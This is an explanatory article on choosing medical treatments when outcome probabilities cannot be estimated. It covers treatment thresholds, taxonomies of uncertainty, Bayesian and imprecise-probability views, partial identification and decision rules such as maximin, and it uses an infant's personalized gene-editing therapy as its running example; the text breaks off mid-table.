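# Choosing medical treatments when the probabilities of outcomes cannot be estimated

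## What deep uncertainty means in medicine

In medicine, decision making under deep uncertainty means choosing a treatment when nobody can estimate how likely its benefits and harms are, or when the people involved cannot agree on how to weigh them. Such choices arise with rare diseases, in new epidemics, and whenever a treatment is first given to a person. Decision theorists, health economists and medical ethicists have written about them, often under other names (severe uncertainty, ambiguity, Knightian uncertainty).

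The parents and doctors of KJ, an infant in Philadelphia, faced one of these choices. KJ had severe carbamoyl phosphate synthetase 1 (CPS1) deficiency, a genetic disorder in which the liver cannot clear ammonia from the blood. The standard treatment is a very low-protein diet, drugs that remove nitrogen, dialysis in a crisis, and eventually a liver transplant. *In Vivo Base Editing for Neonatal Inborn Errors of Metabolism* estimates that even with this treatment, about half of the babies who fall ill as newborns die in early infancy. For the survivors, the lifelong regime is burdensome and only partly protective. The alternative was a gene-editing drug made for KJ alone. Penn Medicine's *World’s first patient treated with personalized CRISPR gene editing therapy* (2025) announced that the treatment had succeeded.

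Before the first infusion, though, nobody could have said what share of such infants the drug would help, because no infant had received it. Laboratory work can show that an editor changes the intended letter of DNA, but not how often the treatment will work in children. The good result does not reveal what the odds had been either, because one success is compatible with a 95% chance of success or a 20% chance.

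### Expected utility and the treatment threshold

The standard method assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the patient. It then selects the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes this method as the basis of decision analysis, which analysts use in cost-effectiveness studies and to draft practice guidelines.

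A sore throat is the everyday case, and *How do physicians decide to treat* uses it. The doctor does not know whether the patient has a streptococcal infection. Antibiotics help if so, and expose the patient to side effects for nothing if not. Suppose the four possible results have these utilities (the numbers are only illustrative):

| Option | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0.70 | 0.90 |
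| Withhold treatment | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Treating gains 0.30 when the disease is present and costs 0.10 when it is absent. Write p for the probability that the disease is present. The expected utilities are then:

- Treat: 0.70p + 0.90(1 − p) = 0.90 − 0.20p
- Withhold: 0.40p + 1.00(1 − p) = 1.00 − 0.60p

The two are equal when 0.40p = 0.10, which gives p = 0.25. The doctor should treat only if p is higher than that. In general, the threshold is the harm divided by the sum of the harm and the benefit, here 0.10/(0.10 + 0.30). In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the same formula as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit to a patient with the disease and H is the net harm to a patient without it. They credit the formula to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer.

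The formula assumes that treatment changes how severe the disease is, but not whether the patient has it. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, also considers a preventive treatment that always stops the disease from developing. With the utilities above, a treated patient would then have a certain utility of 0.90 and an untreated patient an expected utility of 1.00 − 0.60p, so the threshold falls to about 0.17. If the treatment only lowers the chance of disease, the doctor needs two probabilities, one for patients who get the treatment and one for patients who do not.

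Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against using the classic formula for diseases that doctors define by the events a treatment is meant to prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot. In these cases the formula counts the clot twice, once in the probability and once in the utility. They instead treat the underlying condition as certain and compare the patient's risk of the event with the treatment's harm divided by its relative risk reduction. If an anticoagulant prevents 80% of recurrences and its bleeding harm is 0.04 on the same scale, the threshold is a 5% risk of recurrence. Guidelines commonly call a five-year recurrence risk above 30% high and one of 3% or less low, but Djulbegovic and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone calculated those cut-offs.

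### When the probability is only a range

Now suppose the evidence places the probability of disease between 0.1 and 0.6, and nobody can defend a narrower range. At 0.1, withholding treatment has an expected utility of 0.94 and treating has 0.88. At 0.6, treating has 0.78 and withholding has 0.64. Maximizing expected utility therefore means withholding treatment at one end of the range and treating at the other, and the method provides no way to choose between the ends.

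This differs from a tie. At exactly p = 0.25 the doctor could flip a coin and the patient would lose nothing in expectation. With a range of 0.1 to 0.6 the choice matters a good deal, since wrongly withholding could cost the patient as much as 0.14 and wrongly treating as much as 0.06. Averaging the ends gives 0.35, which would favour treatment, but by assumption no evidence favours the middle of the range over any other point in it. (Many Bayesians would reply that a clinician can always form a personal probability and should use it.)

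Manski points out that choosing well between two treatments requires knowing only whether the probability is above or below the threshold. A range of 0.3 to 0.9 is wider than 0.1 to 0.6, but it settles the choice in favor of treatment because all of it lies above the threshold. Even a range as narrow as 0.2 to 0.3 leaves the choice open if the threshold falls inside it, as it does here. Working out the threshold before estimating the probability can therefore save effort, since a crude estimate is sometimes enough.

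We can also rule out some options without knowing any probabilities. Suppose an older drug would give 0.70 if the disease is present and 0.85 if it is absent. The newer drug in the table does equally well in the first state and better in the second, so it dominates the older one, and no value of p makes the older drug the better choice. But neither treating nor withholding dominates the other, so dominance cannot settle the choice between them. *Treatment Choice in Heterogeneous Populations Using Experiments without Covariate Data* (2013) states the general result that a planner who lacks the needed probabilities can eliminate dominated treatment rules but cannot rank those that remain. Ranking them takes an additional rule, such as maximin or minimax regret, and each rule needs its own defence.

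### Risk and deep uncertainty

In this vocabulary, risk is uncertainty in which people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities well enough to calculate with them. The word does not imply danger. A coin toss and a routine operation with a well-documented 2% complication rate are both cases of risk.

The economist Frank Knight made the distinction between risk and uncertainty famous in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed in a group of instances, and "uncertainty" for cases where they do not, usually because the situation is so unusual that no group of similar cases exists. KJ's treatment fits the second description. Knight allowed that even a unique case can have a real probability if someone can calculate how often it would succeed in a hundred imagined trials. A surgeon might be able to do this for an operation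 that nobody has performed if the operation consisted of familiar steps that had known failure rates and did not interact.

Knight also wrote that the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty makes no difference to conduct when only a single case is at stake, because people turn their opinion into a rough probability and act on it. Keynes (1937) argued similarly in *The General Theory of Employment* that some matters, such as the prospect of a European war, offer no basis for "any calculable probability whatever", but that the need to act drives people to behave as though they had calculated one. This seems right as a description of behaviour, and many clinicians would recognise it, but it is a weaker guide to what anyone should do. In the example above, a doctor who settles on 0.2 withholds treatment and one who settles on 0.3 gives it, and the evidence cannot show which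 is wrong.

The definition of deep uncertainty now in common use comes from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, and it covers more than probabilities. In RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, the condition exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the model, meaning how the main factors affect one another (in medicine, how the disease and the treatment work);
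- the probabilities of the important quantities;
- how to value the possible outcomes against each other.

RAND researchers developed methods for making long-range public policy under such conditions. Lempert, Popper and Bankes, for example, applied them to sustainable development in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. *Severe Uncertainty in Science, Medicine, and Technology* (Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi, 2022) applies the definition to medicine and widens it to include doubt about which theory of rational choice is correct. Its medical example is prognosis. Doctors often lack the information to assign a probability to a particular future event, and the patient's illness may take a course that nobody had imagined.

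The third item on RAND's list can matter even when the probability is exact. Suppose everyone accepts a 0.30 probability of disease in the earlier example. With a threshold of 0.25, the doctor should treat. But a patient who dreads the side effects might count them twice as heavily, which raises the harm from 0.10 to 0.20 and the threshold to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.30) = 0.40. The probability is now below the threshold, so the doctor should not treat that patient. If the patient is a competent adult with settled views, the doctor uses the patient's weights and the uncertainty is not deep. It becomes deep when the patient does not know how to weigh the outcomes, or when the patient is a newborn and the adults disagree about how to weigh them.

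### Ordinary doubt and small samples

*The Tenerife moment in health professions’ education* sorts the uncertainty doctors routinely face into diagnostic (the findings conflict), prognostic (the course of the illness is unpredictable) and therapeutic (several treatments are reasonable). It holds that the probabilities are indeterminate in much of everyday clinical work. Attema, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2018) similarly write in *Ambiguity preferences for health* that objective probabilities are unknown in most medical decisions. Taken at face value, these claims would make nearly all of medicine a case of deep uncertainty, and the term would stop being useful.

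With the sore throat, the doctor does not know whether this patient has a streptococcal infection but does know roughly how common it is among similar patients. That rough figure is often enough to show whether the probability is above or below the treatment threshold. If it is not, the doctor can take a swab. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) builds testing into the method by replacing the single threshold with two. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats above the upper one, and tests first in between. A rough estimate or an available test can resolve most ordinary doubt. Uncertainty is deep when defensible estimates still fall on both sides of the threshold and no test can narrow the range in time, or when the dispute is about the model or the values. The distinction is a matter of degree, and some cases will be hard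 to classify.

Imprecision from a small sample is another, separate problem. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers in China gave the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir to 99 patients with severe disease and standard care alone to 100. Within 28 days, 19 patients in the first group and 25 in the second had died. Mortality was 5.8 percentage points lower with the drugs, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 17.3 points lower to 5.7 points higher. Manski objects to the trial's conclusion that the drugs had shown no benefit, arguing that the figures were suggestive, though not definitive, evidence of one. Either way, a larger trial would reduce the imprecision, and one with a hundred times as many patients would have an interval about a tenth as wide.

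Other gaps do not shrink as a trial enrolls more patients. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the example of missing outcomes. If a trial loses track of 20% of its patients for unknown reasons, and 30% of the rest relapse, the true relapse rate could be anywhere from 24% (if none of the missing patients relapsed) to 44% (if all of them did). Enrolling a hundred thousand patients would not narrow that range if a fifth of them still dropped out. Econometricians call this an identification problem, and Manski observes that only better data can reduce it.

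A small sample and an identification problem can look identical on the day of the decision, because either can leave a range that falls on both sides of the threshold. A small sample requires more patients, while an identification problem requires a different kind of study or a believable assumption. KJ's doctors faced a harder version of both problems, because the drug was designed for one child and no earlier patient had received it.

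### The table of options, states and outcomes

The small table for the sore throat is an instance of a general layout that works with or without probabilities. Each row is an option. Each column is a state of the world, one way the unknown facts could turn out. Exactly one state is true, the people deciding do not know which, and their choice does not change it. Each cell holds the outcome of that option in that state. For KJ, a simplified version might look like this:

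| Option | The editor works without serious harm | The editor does nothing | The editor causes serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the gene-editing drug | Liver clears more ammonia; milder disease | Course of standard care, plus the burden of the infusions | Injury or death from the drug |
| Standard care alone | Usual course of the disease | Usual course of the disease | Usual course of the disease |

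Neither row dominates, since the drug is better in the first column and worse in the other two. The bottom row is the same in every column because the editor's effects don't matter to a child who never receives it. That row is also closer to risk than to deep uncertainty, since doctors have seen other infants with the disease. But the 50% mortality estimate is for babies who fall ill as newborns, and KJ had already survived several months in hospital, so it doesn't directly give his own chances without the drug.

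The cells in this table contain words, and converting them to utilities would require scoring, for instance, survival with brain damage against death. The columns may also be incomplete, because a table cannot include a harm that nobody has thought of. *Manifestations and implications of uncertainty for improving healthcare systems* counts the inability to list every outcome as part of what distinguishes uncertainty from risk.

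### Who decides

Clinicians propose the rows of such a table, describe the states as well as they can, and usually recommend an option. They may decline to offer a treatment they think harmful or futile. The patient says how much the outcomes matter and accepts or refuses what the clinicians offer. If the patient cannot decide, a surrogate does, and a young child's surrogate is normally a parent.

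A clinical ethics committee is a hospital body that advises on individual patients, often after the family and the medical team have disagreed. In most hospitals its advice is not binding. A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the US, must approve a study on people before researchers may begin it. It judges whether the study's risks are reasonable and whether participants will understand them, but each person remains free to refuse. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set the terms on which doctors may give people a drug before it is approved, and decide whether a company may sell it.

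KJ's parents could therefore refuse the gene editor, but they could get it only if his doctors were willing to give it. In the United States, an unapproved drug of this kind also needs the FDA's permission and an IRB's review.

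## Finding out whether a usable probability exists

If KJ's doctors had simply asked how likely the gene editor was to help him, the answer would have been that nobody knew. That answer gives no hint of what to do next. Perhaps nobody has studied the treatment, or a study exists that the doctor has not seen, or people disagree about what would count as helping. The first step is therefore to split the question up. Schnarr and Mertz (2022), in *States of Uncertainty, Risk–Benefit Assessment and Early Clinical Research*, divide it into three:

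- What are the possible outcomes?
- How likely is each of them?
- How good or bad would each of them be?

People can know the answer to one of these questions but not the others. The parents of a deaf child may have good figures on how often cochlear implants work and still not know whether they want one, because the deaf community regards the operation as a disruption of its culture, and more trial data would not help them decide that.

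### Seven states of uncertainty

Schnarr and Mertz combine the possible answers into seven states, one for uncertainty in general and six for specific forms of it. Their examples come from gene therapy and genome editing and describe the evidence as of 2022.

| State (common name) | Outcomes | Likelihoods | Value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic uncertainty (the general term) | Known or not | Known or not | Known or not | Any of those below |
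| Eventuation uncertainty (risk) | Known | Known | Known | Leukaemia caused by the virus that carries the new gene, after stem-cell therapy for X-SCID |
| Evaluation uncertainty (ambiguity) | Known | Known | Unknown | Whether modifying a type of stem cell makes it work better or worse in patients over the long term |
| Definiteness uncertainty (indefiniteness) | Known | Rough estimate only | Known or not | How fast the immune system recovers after gene therapy for X-SCID |
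| Probability uncertainty (indeterminacy) | Known | Unknown | Known or not | Cancer-causing damage when an editor cuts blood stem cells' DNA in the wrong place |
| Contingence uncertainty (vagueness) | Tentative | Unknown | Known or not | Harm from the intended mutations in babies whose CCR5 gene a researcher edited |
| Complete uncertainty (ignorance) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Long-term effects of unintended mutations in the same babies |

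X-SCID is an inherited disorder that leaves infants with almost no immune defence. CCR5 is the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, and the researcher hoped to make the babies immune to the virus. Some Europeans carry a natural CCR5 mutation that does them little harm, apart from making them more susceptible to West Nile virus. But editing can produce a wider range of mutations, and nobody can rule out that some of them are harmful.

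The leukaemia example fits poorly in the row for risk. The trials had treated only five to ten patients each and had found no case in which the inserted gene did this kind of damage. Even if the true rate were 10%, a trial of ten patients would find no cases about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Schnarr and Mertz concede that one could also class the example as definiteness uncertainty, which seems the better label. Their measles vaccination example is a clearer case of risk, with about 95% of successful immunizations causing no side effects and about 5% causing a rash and fever.

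Even a rough probability is much more useful to decision-makers than none. If 2% of the animals in a laboratory study died or fell ill from a drug, the figure will not apply exactly to humans, but it helps researchers judge whether to try the drug in people.

One treatment can belong in several rows, so it makes more sense to label each outcome than the treatment. In KJ's case, the doctors could name the outcome they hoped for (his liver clears more ammonia) but couldn't say how likely it was. They could also name some of the possible harms. A harm nobody had thought of would belong in the last row.

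### Han's taxonomy

An older classification sorts medical uncertainty differently. Han, Babrow and colleagues, in *Uncertainty in health care*, restate a taxonomy from 2011 that asks where the uncertainty comes from, what it is about, and who has it. It has three sources:

- probability, the randomness that remains even when a doctor can say "a 20% chance of benefit";
- ambiguity, when the information about the probability is missing, unreliable or imprecise, as in "a 10–30% chance of benefit";
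- complexity, when the information is hard to understand, for instance because several risk factors interact.

The uncertainty can be about scientific, practical or personal matters. The patient, the clinician or anyone else with a stake in the decision can be uncertain.

Schnarr and Mertz's questions are more helpful for deciding whether a usable probability exists, because Han's sources of uncertainty do not separate doubt about how likely an outcome is from doubt about how good it would be. Han and colleagues also define uncertainty as conscious awareness of one's own ignorance. By that definition, a harm nobody has thought of is not a case of uncertainty, whereas Schnarr and Mertz count it as the most extreme case. The advantage of Han's scheme is that it covers who is uncertain. A doctor may know that the range is 10–30% while the patient has heard only "20%", and the doctor can close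 that gap by mentioning the range.

The two schemes also use "ambiguity" differently. Schnarr and Mertz use it to mean doubt about value, while Han and colleagues, like decision theorists, use it to mean doubt about the probability.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete. According to *Navigating the uncertainty*, Pomare and colleagues checked it against 94 articles on uncertainty among healthcare providers and found two sources of uncertainty missing, one related to healthcare systems and one to ethics. They also argued that the sources overlap in practice, which matches KJ's case.

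### Whether anyone can close the gap

Once the doctor knows what is missing, the next question is whether anyone could supply it before the decision must be made. Schnarr and Mertz trace uncertainty to the thing under study, the state of the evidence, and what the individual researcher knows. For a clinician, this gives four possibilities.

Sometimes the missing fact concerns the patient, and a swab, a scan or a longer conversation will reveal it. *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine* lists the ways clinicians try to find it: a more detailed interview, more tests, referral, close follow-up, admission to hospital, trying a treatment, or waiting. Each has drawbacks, and clinicians who handle the uncertainty badly can delay the diagnosis or order too many tests and treatments. A test is worth ordering only if some possible result would change the choice of treatment.

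Sometimes the knowledge exists but the doctor is unaware of it. This gap takes the least effort to close but is also the easiest to overlook, since a doctor who has never heard of a patient registry has no particular reason to look for one.

In other cases nobody knows the probability, but a study could estimate it. The study is useful only if it would finish in time for the decision and could supply the missing information. A larger trial does not help if outcomes are still missing for a fifth of its patients, as in the earlier example. KJ's drug could not be tested in a trial of other infants because it was made for him.

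The last possibility is that no study would help. Some of the variation between patients may be irreducibly random, and a family cannot determine from data how they should value a longer life with disability against a shorter one without it. Schnarr and Mertz also put the novelty of a treatment in this group, though a treatment usually stops being new once enough people have had it.

### The Bayesian objection

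Many Bayesians would object to this whole procedure. They treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, so a doctor who cannot find one in the literature still has her own. They argue that she will use it whether or not she admits it.

In the sore throat example, treatment is the better choice if the probability of a streptococcal infection is above 0.25. A doctor who treats is therefore acting as though the probability is at least 0.25, even if she says she has no idea. Worse side effects raise this threshold, so if she were offered a series of drugs with worse and worse side effects, the point at which she stopped prescribing would show what probability she was acting on. The Bayesian says that since she cannot avoid acting on some number, she should state it, so that colleagues can criticise it and new evidence can be used to correct it.

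The statistician Leonard Savage gave this view its mathematical foundation in 1954. He proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy seven postulates of rationality chooses as if she had assigned a single probability to each state of the world and then maximized expected utility. The important postulate here is the sure-thing principle. If two options lead to the same result in some state, that result should not affect the choice between them. For example, if a doctor doesn't know whether an infection is viral or bacterial, and two antibiotics are equally useless against the viral one, she should choose between them by how well they treat the bacterial one, however bad the viral infection would be.

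A second argument, from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, concerns sure losses. Suppose someone will pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if a drug works, and $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it fails. If she buys both, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1 either way. A sure loss like this can't happen to someone whose betting odds obey the laws of probability.

That argument shows only that the numbers must fit together. In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) tries to show that there must be a single number rather than a range. His example is a pair of bets, but the same figures work for two drugs. Suppose drug A shortens an illness by 15 days if the infection is viral and lengthens it by 10 days if it is bacterial. Drug B lengthens the illness by 10 days if the infection is viral and shortens it by 15 days if it is bacterial. The doctor can offer A and then B, their effects add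 up, and no new information will arrive in between. A patient who takes both will be ill for five fewer days, whichever infection it is.

If the doctor has a single probability of bacterial infection, she will always give at least one of the drugs, since A is worth giving below 0.6 and B is worth giving above 0.4. Suppose instead that her probability is the range from 0.1 to 0.8. Each drug is worth giving at one end of the range but not at the other, so giving it seems optional. She may therefore withhold both, which leaves the patient five days worse off than taking both would, whichever infection it is. She could avoid this by always acting on the midpoint of her range, 0.45, but then, as Elga points out, the range makes no difference to what she does.

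Under Elga's conclusion, two doctors could look at the same evidence and reasonably settle on different probabilities, such as 0.2 and 0.3, provided each has a definite number.

### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known reply to Savage is a thought experiment in Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in a proportion that nobody will disclose. You draw one marble, and each of these bets pays $100 if it wins:

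| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, choosing the bet whose chance they know each time. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers I to II must think red more likely than blue, but to prefer IV to III they must think "blue or yellow" more likely than "red or yellow", and so blue more likely than red.

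The pattern also violates Savage's sure-thing principle. If the marble is yellow, bets I and II both pay nothing, and bets III and IV both pay $100. If we ignore yellow, I is the same bet as III and II is the same bet as IV. A person who follows this principle and prefers I to II must therefore prefer III to IV.

Ellsberg held that people who choose this way are not confused. He described the behaviour as "deliberate and orderly", and said that nobody could infer meaningful probabilities from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls the preferences a robust finding, though by no means universal, and cites some later experiments in which they were rarer. It also reports a competing explanation from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who think that people are applying a rule of thumb from ordinary life, where someone who offers you a bet with hidden odds may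 well have rigged it. (Patients' and doctors' own attitudes to unknown probabilities come up later, with shared decisions.)

Ellsberg's example refutes the claim that every choice reveals a probability, at least for people who choose the way he described. It can't show that they are right to choose that way, and a committed Bayesian will say that they should reconsider. But Savage meant his postulates as standards that a person would want to meet on reflection, so it counts against them that thoughtful people keep their preferences even after understanding that these conflict with the postulates.

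### Where a precise number would come from

The more practical difficulty for the Bayesian is where the probability comes from. A doctor may give a drug that has helped 50 of 100 patients a 0.5 probability of success. She may give the same probability to a drug that nobody has ever taken, if she has no reason to think success more or less likely than failure. The two probabilities are then equal even though only the first is based on evidence.

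Bayesians answer that the difference between the two drugs appears when new evidence arrives. On a standard assumption that every success rate is equally probable at the start, one more success raises the familiar drug's probability from 0.5 to about 0.505, while a first success raises the untried drug's from 0.5 to 0.67. This is correct and useful for planning a trial, but it does not affect a choice that must be made today and will not be repeated, because the two drugs have the same expected utility until the next patient takes one.

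The starting assumption also depends on how one describes the problem. Suppose a doctor knows only that a new drug's half-life in the body is between one and four hours. If she treats every half-life in that range as equally likely, the chance that it is under two hours is 1/3. She could just as well describe the drug by how fast the body clears it, which is proportional to one divided by the half-life. If she treats every clearance rate as equally likely, the chance of a half-life under two hours becomes 2/3. She has the same facts in both cases and no evidence for either assumption.

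Savage's theorem does not help determine whether a usable probability exists. As Manski notes, its probabilities are constructed from a pattern of choices and need not have any relation to objective reality. A doctor whose choices are perfectly consistent can therefore still be badly wrong about how likely each outcome is.

A forced choice also doesn't always reveal a belief. If the sore-throat doctor puts the probability at exactly 0.25, she is indifferent between treating and not treating, so a slightly safer antibiotic should be enough to make her treat. If the evidence allows anything from 0.1 to 0.6, the safer antibiotic lowers the threshold from 0.25 to perhaps 0.23, which is still inside that range, so she is as undecided as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this sort of insensitivity to small improvements to distinguish being undecided from being indifferent.

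### Using a set of probabilities

A middle position keeps the mathematics of probability but does not require a single number. The doctor represents her belief by all the probabilities that the evidence allows, and updates each of them by the ordinary rules when new evidence comes in. If the same treatment is best under all the updated probabilities, she can choose it without deciding which of them is right.

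Suppose the probability of a streptococcal infection lies between 0.1 and 0.6, and the doctor has a test that is right 90% of the time in both infected and uninfected patients. A positive result moves the range to between 0.50 and 0.93, and a negative one moves it to between 0.01 and 0.14. Since the treatment threshold is 0.25, she should treat after a positive test and withhold treatment after a negative one, whichever starting probability in the original range is correct.

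A doctor who starts with the full range from 0 to 1 can never learn anything from such a test, because the members who began at 0 and 1 stay there and every value in between is still represented. Philosophers call this belief inertia. The statistician Peter Walley accepted it as a consequence of claiming total ignorance, and observed that slightly narrower starting ranges can give reasonable results. This is a reason to exclude the extremes whenever there are good grounds for doing so.

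Evidence can also widen a range of probabilities, an effect known as dilation. In a blinded trial that assigns patients by a coin toss, the probability that a given patient is getting the drug is 0.5. Suppose the doctor then learns that the patient's bottle is labelled "A", but has no idea whether A means the drug or the placebo. She can't rule out any probability that A means the drug, so her range widens from 0.5 to everything between 0 and 1. A label "B" would have had the same effect. It seems strange that she becomes less certain whichever label she reads. The usual defence is that the label is informative to anyone with a view about what it means, and she hasn't ruled out any of those views.

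The doctor can treat Elga's two drugs as a single decision, choosing between A, B, both, or neither. Giving both dominates giving neither, so she can exclude "neither" without any probabilities, as long as she sticks to the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics found a decision rule for sets of probabilities that forbids refusing both bets, and that Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. It adds that the rule gives counterintuitive results in other problems.

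Despite their philosophical differences, a careful Bayesian and someone who uses a set of probabilities do much the same calculations when comparing treatments. The Bayesian tries several starting probabilities to see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, the Bayesian picks one probability and acts on it, while someone using a set needs a different rule for choosing.

### Asking experts

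When data are lacking, doctors often ask colleagues who have seen similar cases. Formal expert elicitation turns such judgements into numbers. An organiser defines the event exactly (say, "alive without a liver transplant at age two") and questions the experts separately, so that the others do not simply adopt the most senior expert's figure. Ideally, the organiser asks for the lowest and highest believable values before the best guess. The experts may then read each other's reasons and revise their answers.

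Averaging experts' probabilities can produce an opinion that none of them holds. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two experts agree that liver damage and infection would occur independently. One gives each harm a probability of 1/3, and the other gives each 2/3. Their probabilities of both harms together are 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18. But the averaged probability of each harm is 1/2, so if the harms were independent, the probability of both would be 1/4. The averaged probabilities therefore imply that the harms are linked, which both experts deny. Reporting the two opinions as a range avoids this and shows the family that the experts disagree.

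Forecasters can be judged by comparing their past forecasts with what happened. Of the patients given a 70% chance of recovery, about 70% should have recovered. Doctors do not always do well by this standard, and they tend to overestimate how long terminally ill patients will live. A first-in-human treatment has no earlier patients whose outcomes could be used to check the forecasts, and the people best placed to make those forecasts are often the drug's developers. Schnarr and Mertz quote a warning from Kimmelman and London that investigators who overestimate the chance of a good outcome may expose participants to unjustified burdens. Elicitation can make an expert's opinion explicit and comparable with others, but it adds no evidence about the drug.

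### Bounds from weak assumptions

When data are not enough to estimate a single probability, they can often still limit it to a range. Manski and other econometricians call this partial identification. They first work out the range using the data and almost no assumptions, then see how much each further assumption narrows it.

This method produced the range of relapse rates in the earlier example, where a fifth of the patients had disappeared. Suppose researchers know what happened to 80% of the patients who received a treatment, and that 60% of the patients they tracked survived. Survival in the whole group was between 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, if all the missing patients died, and 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68, if they all lived. The gap between the bounds equals the share of patients who are missing.

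Researchers commonly assume instead that the missing patients did as well as the others, which gives exactly 0.60. That may be false, since patients could have dropped out because they were too ill to travel or because they felt well and saw no point in coming back. A weaker assumption is that the missing patients did no better than the rest, which gives a range of 0.48 to 0.60. A clinician who knows why people leave such trials may find that assumption easy to believe.

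The same reasoning applies to records from ordinary practice, which don't show how patients would have done on a treatment they did not get. If 40% of patients received a drug and 70% of them survived, then the survival rate if everyone had received it could be from 28% to 88%. Random assignment with complete follow-up removes this problem because it makes the patients who got the drug comparable to those who did not.

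Combining sources can narrow a range considerably. In Manski's example, the records of three clinicians put a treatment's survival probability in the ranges [0.4, 0.7], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.5, 1]. If their patients respond to the treatment alike, the true value must lie in all three ranges, and so between 0.5 and 0.6. The lower bound comes from the widest range, and the narrowest has no effect on the result. If one clinician sees much sicker patients than the others, the assumption that patients respond alike may fail, and the combined range may not contain the true value for any of the three groups of patients. If the ranges had not overlapped, the assumption would have been shown to be false.

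Bounds can also help with a new procedure made up of familiar steps. Suppose one step succeeds in 90% of patients and the next in 80%. If the two outcomes are independent, both steps succeed in 72% of patients. If their relationship is unknown, the figure could be as low as 70% (if both steps never fail in the same patient) or as high as 80% (if the first step fails only in patients in whom the second also fails). A ten-point range may be narrow enough to base a decision on, provided that each step's success rate still holds when a surgeon combines them.

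Manski's law of decreasing credibility says that a conclusion becomes less believable as the assumptions behind it get stronger. Someone who wants a narrower range must make stronger assumptions, and will then persuade fewer people.

Whether a range of probabilities is too wide to be useful depends partly on the alternative treatment. A range of 0.28 to 0.88 for survival with a drug will rarely decide between treatments, but if standard care has a survival rate of 0.25, it shows that the drug does better on survival. Researchers often complain that such ranges are too wide to use, and many still prefer a single estimate, even one with weak support. The statistician William Cochran came to the same view of the ranges in his own early work on surveys with missing answers. But the width comes from the data and the assumptions, and giving a single number only hides it.

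### False precision and false ignorance

Two opposite mistakes are possible at this step. One is false precision, giving a single figure that the evidence does not support. Suppose standard care has a well-established survival rate of 55%, while the rate for the new treatment lies between 48% and 68%. A doctor who assumes that the missing patients resembled the others will tell the family that survival is 60% with the new treatment and 55% without it. The family will think the figures favour the new treatment, when its survival rate could be seven percentage points lower.

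Manski blames this mistake on incentives, because the scientific community rewards strong findings and the public wants clear recommendations. Andreoletti and colleagues observe that people often ignore severe uncertainty because exact methods handle it badly. They also observe that prognosis still relies on probabilistic risk even where the probabilities are lacking.

The other mistake is to declare ignorance when usable data exist. Suppose that survival with standard care is 0.40 instead of 0.55. The new treatment's whole range, from 0.48 to 0.68, is then above the standard care rate, so the new treatment is better for survival even if every missing patient died. A doctor who says only that "nobody knows the survival rate" is telling the truth, but the family may decline the treatment as a result. When the survival rate with standard care falls inside the range, as 0.55 does, the doctor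 and family need a rule for choosing between options using only the bounds.

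## Decision rules that use only ranges of outcomes

Suppose a doctor can give a standard treatment, A, or a new one, B. The evidence shows that one-year survival is between 0.40 and 0.60 with A and between 0.25 and 0.90 with B, but it doesn't justify narrower ranges or show which values within them are more likely. Ranges like these could come from trials that lost track of some patients. For simplicity, assume that only survival matters and that any value in A's range can occur with any value in B's.

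Neither treatment dominates the other. B is better if survival is 0.90 with B and 0.40 with A, but A is better if survival is 0.60 with A and 0.25 with B. The doctor therefore needs another rule to choose between them. Manski (2020), in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, says that no rule for choosing among undominated options is optimal, though several are reasonable. He quotes the statistician Thomas Ferguson's definition of a reasonable rule as one that is "better than just guessing". The reasonable rules lead to different choices between A and B.

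### Maximin

Maximin compares the lower ends of the treatments' outcome ranges and selects the treatment with the higher one. The lower end is 40% survival for A and 25% for B, so the doctor gives A. If these bounds are right, at least 40% of such patients will survive, whereas with B as few as 25% might.

Maximin depends only on each treatment's worst case, so its guarantee can mean giving up a large possible benefit. Suppose A's range were 0.26 to 0.27 instead. Maximin would still select A, although B could save up to 64 more patients in every hundred and at worst would save two fewer.

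Maximin can also lead a decision maker to ignore evidence. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2025), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, study a policymaker who must decide in advance how to respond to data that will only place the benefit of a new policy within bounds. They prove that under maximin the policymaker keeps the status quo whatever the data show. Roughly, this is because the new policy is worse than the old one in some possible states, and in those states any plan that sometimes adopts it does worse than a plan that never does. A doctor could avoid this by applying maximin only after using the data to work out new bounds, but she would be departing from the plan that maximin recommended beforehand.

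### Minimax regret

Minimax regret compares each treatment with the best one available in the same state. Two extreme states matter:

| State | Survival with A | Survival with B | Regret of A | Regret of B |
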